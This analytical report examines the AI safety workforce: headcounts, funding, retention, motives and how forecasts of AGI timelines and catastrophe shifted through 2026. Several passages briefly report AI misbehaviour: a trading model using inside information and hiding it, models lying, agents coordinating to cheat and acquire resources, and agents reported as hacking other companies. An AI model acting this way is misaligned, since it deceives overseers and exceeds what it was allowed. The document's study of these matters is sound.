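Safety staff at the AI companies are the hardest to count. The list has 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none at xAI. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people focused on making AI safe at the same four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the forum writer had found 25. The column does not define a safety job, so its figure may include people who moderate content or write policy, while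 the forum writer counted mainly teams with a published safety research agenda.

### How fast the field has grown

The forum writer fitted a curve to the years from 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of technical FTEs grew by 21% a year. That rate is probably too low for recent years, because the writer assumed each organisation had its 2025 staff numbers from the year it was founded, which inflates the early counts and makes later growth look slower. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started.

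Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals gives higher growth rates of 40% a year overall (from 400 to 1,100 people) and 26% a year for technical workers (from 300 to 600). These rates are probably too high, because the 2025 list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's count.

There seems to be no equally detailed count for 2026, and an April 2026 review of hiring in the field found no reliable headcount. If the technical workforce grew by another 21% and the non-technical workforce by 30%, the writer's growth rate for it, the total would have reached nearly 1,400 by September 2026. Using Olson's figure for the four companies would add almost 300. A reasonable guess is therefore that 1,400 to 1,700 people have AI safety as their main job, though a broader definition would give a higher total. Sulzhenko's *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes an estimate of "a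 few thousand people" working on the most important risks from very capable AI.

### Who employs and pays them

Sorting the 2025 list by type of employer roughly shows where people work. The last column uses a figure of 373 people at the leading companies instead of the list's 105.

| Employer | FTEs on the 2025 list | Share | Share with the higher company figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | About 605 | 55% | 44% |
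| Universities | About 185 | 17% | 13% |
| Governments | About 135 | 12% | 10% |
| Leading AI companies | About 110 | 10% | 27% |
| Other companies | About 75 | 7% | 5% |

Companies and governments mostly pay safety staff from their own budgets, while nonprofits rely largely on donations. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, according to the April review. No source gives the share of jobs that depend on its funding. If it pays for half of the nonprofit jobs, those would make up 22–27% of jobs in the whole field. The true share could be lower, because some nonprofits earn money from contracts, or higher, because Coefficient Giving also supports university researchers.

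The April review cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If they came to think the risk was small, nonprofit jobs could disappear before most researchers had changed their minds. But a grantmaker who remained worried could keep the field going after it became unfashionable. According to the review, an Anthropic IPO would probably bring in more money than the field was ready to manage. More donors would make the field less dependent on one funder's estimate of the risk.

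Information on pay is sparse. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offers fellows $15,000 for twelve weeks, equivalent to $65,000 a year, plus housing, meals, travel and $12,000 to spend on computing. According to the April review, technical jobs usually pay better than jobs in recruiting and training people for the field, and people who found or run organisations are often rewarded no more than researchers. In the earlier inequality (B + T + P > A), technical researchers therefore have higher pay, P, than many colleagues. They also have better alternatives, A, because AI companies want similar skills for other work.

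### Which jobs would exist anyway

Some safety work would continue even if everyone thought catastrophe unlikely. A company that sells a chatbot to banks needs it to keep customers' data private and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. It will pay people to attack the system and find weaknesses before criminals do. The April review reports that nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information security skills. Regulators also need staff for as long as the law gives them duties. The 2025 list includes 50 full-time equivalent staff at the European AI Office.

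Other jobs would have much less purpose. Advocacy groups have about 80 FTEs on the list, including 20 at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Eight people work on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason. About eleven work on AI control, which aims to prevent a system from doing damage even if the system is trying to. Together these jobs make up about 9% of the list.

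Most of the field falls between these groups. A bank might pay for interpretability research to learn why a model refused a loan, but it would care little whether the model was hiding a long-term goal. The same researcher could study either question with similar methods. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits with 50 FTEs between them, test whether models can act dangerously on their own. Their skills would still be useful for testing ordinary reliability, but someone would have to pay for the tests.

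Between 29% and 42% of the people in the table work for companies or governments, which have commercial or legal reasons to employ safety staff. Some of those jobs may still be insecure, and the work could change. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president. After such a merger, a researcher could move from studying loss of control to making a product more reliable without changing employer, a change that wouldn't show up in a headcount.

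### Why people enter

The best recent evidence on motives comes from interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field in 2026. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that they worried about existential and catastrophic risk and wanted to use their experience on problems that mattered. They also spoke of a sense of responsibility, which parenthood or working close to the technology had strengthened. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Most of the 18 had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same team, so they were probably keener than the average applicant.

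Only part of this motivation would fade with the risk of catastrophe. A former official who wants to do useful work on AI could do it at an ordinary regulator. Some interviewees also said that recent job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies had pushed experienced people to look for work with a mission. These people had worse alternatives than usual, so they could leave if hiring elsewhere recovered, even if their view of AI stayed the same.

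Many more people want to work in AI safety than the field can take. In interviews, employers reported receiving hundreds of applications for single jobs, including 670 for one post. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). With half as many applicants, it would still have had about nine per offer. Applications could therefore fall a long way before intake did, though MATS might lose some of its strongest candidates sooner, since they tend to have the best offers elsewhere.

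### How likely they think catastrophe is, and of what kind

The most recent sample of people close to the field is the 59 leaders surveyed in February 2026. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%, and nine of them put it at 70% or above. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, a 2021 poll of people working on AI risk, found median answers of 20% and 30% to two questions about very bad outcomes. Many of its respondents said their figures were uncertain or unstable, or might change if they spent more time on the question. Researchers this unsure of their estimates could lower them without dramatic new evidence.

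People outside the field also give high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard discussion gave an average of 50.5% before it began. The question was adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was 5%. The two questions differed slightly and AI had advanced in between, but most of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend. The audience's average was also well above the leaders' 34%, so fear of AI alone does not determine who makes a career of AI safety.

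These percentages cover several dangers. One of the 59 leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control of their future. Another thought that most of the extinction risk came from indirect effects, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. A researcher who became confident that AI would not kill everyone could still worry that people would lose control.

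Concentration of power is a separate concern because it could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted. Of the 59 leaders, 43 thought people working on existential risk should put more effort into preventing a small group from using AI to seize lasting control. They leaned slightly towards spending less on AI that seizes power by itself. The organisers had circulated memos on the subject, and a critic thought this had influenced the answers. Even so, many leaders already had a second reason to work on AI if their fear of runaway systems faded.

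Other institutions might work on preventing misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists. One leader argued that national security agencies were likely to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, so the field should give it less attention. Biologists and security experts could also continue that work without calling it AI safety, since governments worried about engineered diseases before modern AI.

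Ordinary harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, matter more to AI researchers in general than to the leaders at the 2026 meeting. Extinction was not among the ten most common concerns in RAI UK's survey, but asking people for their greatest worry can miss lesser ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may have made people more worried, or worried people may have been more likely to read them.

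### Estimates of how many people leave

No organisation appears to publish a yearly exit rate for AI safety staff. The closest substitutes come from effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with the field but also includes people who work on global poverty or animal welfare. In 2020 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated how many people would drop out of effective altruism over five years. *Retention in EA* sets out the results:

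| Type of person | Estimated drop-out over five years |
|---|---|
| Highly engaged, with many ties to other members | 10% |
| Among the 2,000 most engaged | 20% |
| Engaged, but with few such ties | 30% |
| Has pledged to donate, but is otherwise uninvolved | 40% |

A loss of 20% over five years is about 4.4% a year. Todd counted people as having dropped out only if they stopped taking part in the movement and also stopped doing any work it considered valuable. A researcher who left AI safety to prevent pandemics would therefore count as having stayed, as would one who fell out with effective altruists but kept a job in AI safety.

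Todd relied partly on small groups whose members his colleagues knew. For example, about ten of the 69 people who attended a 2014 retreat had dropped out six years later. They included one of the 24 speakers and about nine of the other 45 attendees (20%). This supports the idea that social ties and status keep people in a cause, but the speakers were probably also the most convinced to begin with.

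The estimates assume that the movement continues in something like its 2020 form, and Todd noted that it had not yet been through a major scandal. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. The estimates also predate most of the growth in AI safety. Many people who have joined the field since then are professionals with no history in effective altruism, and nobody knows whether they leave at the same rate.

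The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and online forum, reached a similar figure. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (2021) followed 129 people who had attended an online conference in 2020 and said they worked for an effective altruist organisation. About 70% had since answered a survey, read a forum post, attended an event or used another of the centre's services. An analyst looked up the remaining 39 and judged that six (4.7% of the total) had left. But people counted as having stayed if they had read even one forum post, so some of them may have left their jobs.

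The centre also calculated that it would need to follow at least 185 people to detect a rise in departures from 5% to 10% a year. The exit rate could therefore have doubled without showing up reliably in a study of 129 people. Most AI safety organisations are much smaller than that, so no single one could tell from its own departures whether the field was losing people unusually fast.

*Retention in EA* also compares Todd's 20% with figures for other groups. Its author spent only a day on the comparison and was unsure of the results. They suggest that 54% of the most involved members of some American Baptist youth groups dropped out within five years, and that 53% to 77% of vegetarians gave up the diet. The dropout rate for applicants to Freedom Summer ranged from 15% to 51%, depending on what counted as staying active. Effective altruists do not seem unusually likely to leave, but none of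 the figures for them comes from a period when the movement had concluded that one of its main causes mattered less.

### What happens to trainees

Graduates of training programmes are easier to track than staff. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of one group of MATS fellows were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing related work. MATS says about 80% of all its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* found the same share among 647 people from nine programmes, most of whom had gone to nonprofits.

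The figure for nine programmes covers only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. The author thinks they make up between a third and a half of all alumni. People who have left for unrelated careers have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship. If, for example, 80% of the visible alumni and 60% of the others stayed, the share of all alumni who stayed would be between 67% and 70%. The author also classified jobs using AI tools and quick personal judgements, and calls the result directional.

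Training programmes have grown so much that either the share of fellows who stay in the field must also fall or the headcounts must be far too low. The April review expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026. If 80% of them stayed, the field would gain at least 1,600 people in one year, more than the entire 2025 count. Even at 40% growth, a field of 1,400 people would add only 560 jobs. Some fellows are taking a second programme, and others will fill jobs that the lists miss. But many are likely to go elsewhere because they can't find a job in the field, whatever they believe about the danger.

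Some alumni go on to build more capable AI. The LinkedIn study estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni from the programme's early years said they worked on AI capabilities. Two were at Anthropic, helping with pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one of those two also described the work as alignment. People can make these moves without having lowered their estimate of risk. Some think a careful company is the best place to reduce that risk, and others may like the work or the salary.

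In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents said they had gained research or technical skills from the programme, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. The skills and the CV would help them get other AI jobs if safety funding fell. The connections might keep them in the field if their friends stayed too.

A survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, suggests turnover may be higher. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report that most were under 30 and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. This is partly because rapid growth brings in many newcomers. If a field grows by a factor g each year and keeps a share s of its people, the share with at least two years' experience is (s ÷ g)². If that share is 40% and the field grows 21% a year, s is about 77%,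 so about 23% leave each year. If the field grows 40% a year, about 11% leave. Both exit rates are well above Todd's 4.4%, but the survey recruited people through an online forum popular with students and newcomers, which would make the field look younger than it is.

### The reasons people give

The best-documented departures are by people who thought the danger was high. In February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week, warning of risks. In September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the danger surged in the following days, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

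Others leave because their funding ends or their organisation closes. Three of the technical groups on the 2025 list had closed in 2024, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Among the 647 programme alumni, 11% had gone on to another fellowship, and a reader of that study wondered how many had done so mainly for the money. People who move from one fellowship to another may leave when the next stipend runs out.

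People who still fear AI could also leave because they doubt their work helps. The alignment researchers in Berg and colleagues' survey generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment. The 2026 leaders' survey let respondents choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15% chose technical safety research. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is likely but her own work is useless gets little reward from belief, B, and might leave for political campaigning or give up.

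The evidence on burnout is indirect. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. That might make exhausting or frightening work harder to sustain, but the survey did not follow anyone who left. In a 2018 study of retention among effective altruists, the author guessed that people usually drifted away for ordinary reasons, such as graduating, having a child, moving to another town or becoming interested in something else.

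None of these studies measured whether people left because they had come to think the risk was lower. Individual researchers have described changing their minds, but nobody seems to have asked a representative group of former staff whether they did. People who left on these grounds would be easy to miss, because they have less reason to talk to newspapers than someone who resigns in protest.

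## AI safety researchers and organisations that changed their estimates

Some people in AI safety have publicly explained why they changed their estimates, and several of them became less worried in 2025 and early 2026. But by November 2026, the best-known forecasters expected very powerful AI much sooner than they had at the start of the year. A later date does not make a catastrophe less likely, so timelines and the probability of catastrophe need separate evidence.

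### Timelines lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's members have kept an unusually full record of their forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, saw an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI roughly as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

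| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2025 Lifland moved his date four years later, a small change compared with the 29 years by which he had brought it forward since 2021. He attributed part of the 2025 change to corrections in the group's model.

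Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. The Guardian reported in a headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". According to the AI Futures Project, reporters had compared the year it previously considered most likely with its new median, the date by which AGI has an even chance of having arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and each of the next few years 10%. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2030. A reporter who compared the two dates would find a three-year delay even though the forecaster had not changed their mind.

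The forecasts then began to shorten. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

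Estimates changed sharply on 10 November. METR, the evaluation group, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

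METR was uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. But Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated from other evidence, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated and its employees' reports of how much AI sped up their work. These simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The dates agree fairly well, though several of the methods use data from the same company.

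One forum writer, imagining that November 2031 arrives without a catastrophe, expects people who now fear one within two or three years to start saying five or ten, and then 15. So far, members of the AI Futures Project have instead moved their dates in both directions and published their reasons.

Most experts outside this group expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting contests. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050.

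The institute also asked 264 of these people in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how much AI would change society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups came to expect a larger effect, but not necessarily a worse one. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

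### No clear trend in the probability of catastrophe

There is much less evidence on how estimates of the probability of catastrophe have changed. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

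| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These answers show how a change in timeline can alter p(doom) indirectly. Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100, considers only these two scenarios, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Their overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If they raise that chance to 60% because of the November 2026 forecasts, their estimate rises to 6.8%, even though they have learned nothing new about whether people can control AI.

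In a 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In 2026 the corresponding figure was 15%, assuming rapid AI progress. The difference does not show that anyone became less worried, because the 2022 experts included specialists in other dangers, such as nuclear war and disease, and did not have to assume rapid progress.

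Median risk estimates among people who work on AI risk were similar in the 2021 poll and the February 2026 survey of leaders, but the questions and respondents differed. Nobody seems to have surveyed the same group of safety workers twice. The alarming figures from autumn 2026, such as Irving's 50%, do not show whether estimates rose or fell either, because a single figure cannot show whether the person who gave it had changed their estimate.

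### People who became less worried

People who publish their revised estimates are not a representative sample, since they tend to enjoy argument and have an audience. Their statements are still the best evidence of motive.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety research organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, is the clearest case of someone who left a safety job because he had become less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he quit in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative work on alignment.

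In his essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argued that language models learn what people value from the text they train on, and that further training makes them better at following a developer's wishes. He cited an experiment in which a model trading shares for a simulated company used inside information and then covered it up. The rate of this behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. From this, he concluded that the model had been guessing what its managers wanted. He also cited a study in which training with a lie detector cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He thought each well-behaved model could help train the next.

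He proposed turning to "the world's actual biggest problems", including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and preventing anyone from becoming a permanent dictator. Three of these can involve AI, so someone who followed his advice might leave alignment research and still work with many of the same colleagues. He also warned that "people working on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger".

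In an online exchange, Garriga-Alonso told Anthropic's researchers to keep going because their work was part of the reason the problem was on track, and said that things would be in terrible shape if everyone quit. His reward from belief (B in the earlier sum) had fallen because he thought one more researcher would add little, a view someone can hold while still believing that the work as a whole is essential.

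*Will we get alignment by default?* introduces a debate about Garriga-Alonso's essay. His opponent, Simon, argued that humanity may get only one attempt at aligning a superhuman system and that current methods are too weak for it. Garriga-Alonso had named a similar objection as the most serious, that models might behave well only because they could not yet take over. He answered that researchers could read the models' reasoning and had never seen them plan a takeover. That answer is weaker after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked other companies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Developers did not want their models to cheat, though cheating falls far short of seizing power.

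David Dalrymple lowered his estimate much further than most and stayed in the field. He is a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. In January 2026, according to Transformer, he cut his probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody made further progress on alignment. He had found current models better aligned than he expected and was hopeful about using AI to supervise other AI.

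Even after that cut, his estimate was large enough to justify the work. Transformer notes that a 5% risk could exceed some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined. Perceived risk may have to fall well below 5% before people who compare dangers this way see a strong case for leaving.

Nathan Young went lower still, reporting in *My AI Vibes are Shifting* (2025) that his estimate had fallen from about 5% to about 1%. He warned that he had written the piece in half an hour and might be very wrong. He still considered AI a very serious issue, but thought the next two years were a time to understand it rather than necessarily to push for a slowdown. So his lower estimate affected the policy he favoured more than his interest in the subject.

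Young's reasons also show how quickly a revision can go out of date. He thought governments would have more time to regulate because forecasts of AGI seemed to be moving later, but this reason became much weaker in November 2026. He also expected revenue to spread among many companies, making it harder for one to dominate, and thought growing public dislike of AI would help restrain it.

Others with low estimates have chosen different kinds of work. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and supplies figures that many safety researchers use, so the move shows that people can easily take such skills to a company that speeds AI up. The move is weaker evidence that falling fear causes such changes, because Epoch's purpose was never only to prevent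 catastrophe. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who wrote for the website *AI Optimism*, argued in 2023 that an AI takeover was only about 1% likely. Belrose still led interpretability research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory. People can study how neural networks work internally out of curiosity or for practical uses, whatever they think about extinction.

### People who became more worried

A person's p(doom) can change more because of a new method than because of news about AI. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum published a p(doom) of 2.76% in June 2025 and one of 17.42% about a year later. For the 2025 estimate, the writer worked through eleven arguments against doom and arrived at 30.63%. The writer then multiplied that figure by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6, which reduced it to 2.76%, because superforecasters and officials seemed unworried and earlier prophecies of doom had failed.

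When the writer returned to the subject, the starting estimate had risen to 42.22%. Under the old method this would have given 3.8%. But the writer had decided that the multipliers were a mistake and used a weighted average instead, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' 0.88%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Almost all of the increase therefore came from the new formula, but a reader who saw only the two headline figures would assume that events had made AI look six times as dangerous. The writer had become more hopeful on one point, because companies and governments had responded to the past year's AI accidents before anything catastrophic happened.

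The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, concentrated for many years on the mathematical theory of alignment. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the research very unlikely to succeed in time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's view that the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods is human extinction, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then wrote a bestselling book on the danger, and a congressman held up the book in the House of Representatives in January 2026.

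MIRI therefore kept its aim but changed how it pursued it. A count of technical safety researchers would have shown a loss, even though the institute was as alarmed as ever. The leaders surveyed in February 2026 also tended to favour non-technical work. The areas they most often chose for significantly more resources included advocacy, policy and US-China relations, while technical research ranked tenth of 14.

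Other insiders have grown more pessimistic but kept working in the field. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, describes the plan that part of the field followed in 2024. Researchers would test models for dangerous abilities and persuade companies to promise to stop if the tests found any. Meanwhile, they would develop ways to control existing systems and prepare research that AI could later help with. The writer, who had helped to propose such promises, thought people had largely done this work. Several companies had adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, and voluntary promises now seemed unlikely to hold, but the writer still answered no to the question in the title.

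A few people have stopped because they feared doing harm. One former employee of an effective altruist organisation left in the month that FTX collapsed, burned out and disillusioned. Years of investment in AI safety seemed to the writer to have mainly accelerated AI, since people inspired by the same ideas had founded OpenAI and Anthropic. The writer later concluded that people should not seek a large influence on the world unless they can be sure it will be good. Because the writer reached this conclusion some years after resigning, it explains the decision to stay away better than the decision to leave. A reader objected that when people with ethical concerns withdraw, they hand control to those willing to take the biggest risks.

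Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 for a similar reason, but with a more public purpose. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI and said that "neither company is acting responsibly".

### Aims beyond preventing a takeover by AI

While some researchers were revising their estimates, the field was also adding aims that would matter even if AI never escaped human control. One is to stop a small group from using AI to seize lasting power. The leaders surveyed in February 2026 rated this most in need of extra effort, with an average of +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Another is to protect the welfare of AI systems, in case some can suffer. Anthropic began a research programme on this in 2025, and one of the leaders wanted more work on digital sentience because it seemed the most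 confused remaining subject.

The broadest new aim is to improve the future beyond survival, and this aim averaged +0.51 in the survey. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, argued for it in his 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, saying that humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of what it might.

Some arithmetic shows why this aim appeals to people who have become less afraid. Suppose a surviving civilisation would achieve 30% of the best possible future and a catastrophe would leave nothing.

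| Chance of catastrophe | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from making a surviving future as good as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 points | 42 points |
| 5% | 1.5 points | 66.5 points |

In the first row, removing the risk saves a 30-point future in the 40% of cases where it would have been lost, a gain of 12 points (0.4 × 30). Improving the future adds the missing 70 points in the 60% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 42 points (0.6 × 70). When the risk falls, the first gain nearly vanishes and the second grows. However, the 30-point value is a guess that nobody can check, and the calculation does not show that anyone knows how to produce either gain.

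The case for working on concentrated power is easier to test against present politics, and it grows stronger if alignment turns out to be easy. People outside the safety community also worry about concentrated power. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two more of the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Franzen, a technology journalist who does not expect AI to kill everyone, fears that some people will use it to oppress and kill others.

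Sceptics can reply that these aims also suit the people already in the field. Researchers, fellowships and donors could stay in place under a new description, much as the polio foundation's chapters did when it took up birth defects. A project to make the long-term future go better can never finish, so its staff will never run out of work. The leaders' agreement may also have been less independent than it looked, because memos circulated before the survey. An organiser answered that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them.

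MacAskill also proposed in 2025 that effective altruism as a whole should adopt the mission of making the transition to a world with AGI go well. He argued in part that the movement had lost its intellectual direction. A reader who liked the mission objected that a movement can do good without constant new ideas and should not depend on them. The exchange recalls Basil O'Connor's search for a disease that would keep his organisation going, although MacAskill also gave reasons for the mission that would hold if effective altruism did not exist.

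The timing weakly supports the more generous view. The leaders favoured new aims while they still thought the danger was high, so they already had a threat to work on. But O'Connor had also started planning years before the vaccine. Garriga-Alonso is a better counterexample because he recommended several of the same causes while giving up a safety job.

Hiring would reveal more about an organisation's priorities than its announcements. An organisation serious about preventing a coup would probably need constitutional lawyers, soldiers and historians of dictatorship, and one serious about AI welfare would need people who study consciousness. The polio foundation recruited outside specialists for its new aims. If safety organisations announce new aims but keep recruiting the same kind of machine learning graduates for the same projects, it will be harder to dismiss the suspicion that they are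 protecting jobs.

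## What the cases predict for AI safety

In the table below, "people" covers volunteers, subscribers and researchers. Several of the losses are rough estimates.

| Case | How the risk fell | Paid or voluntary | Breadth of aim | Main funding | The people | The organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio foundation | A vaccine removed it | Volunteers, some paid experts | One disease | Small public gifts | Many volunteers left, number unknown | Took up birth defects and survived |
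| Suffrage association | Women won the vote | Voluntary | The vote, partly as a means to other reforms | Members and supporters | About nine tenths left | Became the League of Women Voters |
| National Woman's Party | Women won the vote | Voluntary | One aim at a time | Members and supporters | Over nine tenths had gone by 1945 | Survived as a small core |
| American peace groups | The Cold War ended | Mostly voluntary | Narrow, then broader | Members, plus foundations for larger groups | Typical membership fell about 30% in four years | About 35% closed in four years |
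| Peak oil groups | New supplies weakened the forecast | Mostly voluntary | One shortage | A few donors | Most drifted away, uncounted | Most closed, stalled or changed subject |
| Zero Population Growth | Famine didn't come and American families shrank | Members, some paid staff | Population, then broader | Subscriptions, later grants and large gifts | About two thirds left in five years | Survives as Population Connection |
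| Jensen's sect in Montana | The date passed | Voluntary | A whole religion | Members | Perhaps half left over 14 years | Survived and set new dates |
| Asteroid search | Better evidence | Paid | Targets that Congress extended | US government | No full count | Budget grew 42-fold in ten years |
| Nuclear winter research | Milder estimates, then the Cold War ended | Paid | One question within climate science | Short government grants | Many could return to related research | Almost stopped by 1994, revived in 2007 |

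### What recurs

Support often fell before the danger did. The polio foundation's income, the peace groups, Zero Population Growth's membership and nuclear winter research all began to shrink before the event that seems to explain the decline. The suffrage organisations are an exception, because their members seem to have left after women won the vote. AI safety could therefore start to lose newcomers and donors after a run of reassuring news, long before researchers agree that the risk has gone.

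Organisations usually outlasted the people who built them. The exceptions were small and poor, such as local peace groups and most peak oil organisations. A well-funded AI safety institute might still exist ten years after the alarm fades, with different staff and a different purpose.

A broad aim helped some organisations, but the polio foundation had a narrow aim and survived because it had the time and money to choose another. Money from people who were not alarmed also helped, as when the government paid for Zero Population Growth's first school lessons. Nuclear winter researchers also had government money but lost it, and unlike the asteroid astronomers, they had no unmet legal target to cite when they asked for more.

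Only the asteroid and nuclear winter cases involve paid researchers, the closest match to AI safety staff, and those two cases ended in opposite ways. Two cases are too few for a useful average, but they suggest asking who will pay for the remaining work and what else the researchers could do.

### A forecast in numbers

In 2025 about 600 people (full-time equivalent) worked on technical AI safety, and their number was growing by 21% a year. Nobody has published their exit rate, so the forecast uses the 4.4% a year estimated for highly engaged effective altruists, which would mean about 26 people leaving in a year. To replace them and still grow by 21%, or 126 people, the field would need about 152 people to join.

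Suppose perceived risk falls, intake halves to 76 and the exit rate doubles to 8.8%, which is 53 people. A year later the field has

600 + 76 − 53 = 623 people,

so it still grows by about 4%. At the doubled exit rate it stops growing only when intake has fallen by about 65%. If nobody joined at all, half of the 600 would still be there after about seven and a half years.

A field could therefore lose much of its appeal without its headcount falling. If 76 people joined and 8.8% left each year, it would have about 700 people after five years, compared with about 1,560 if the old growth had continued.

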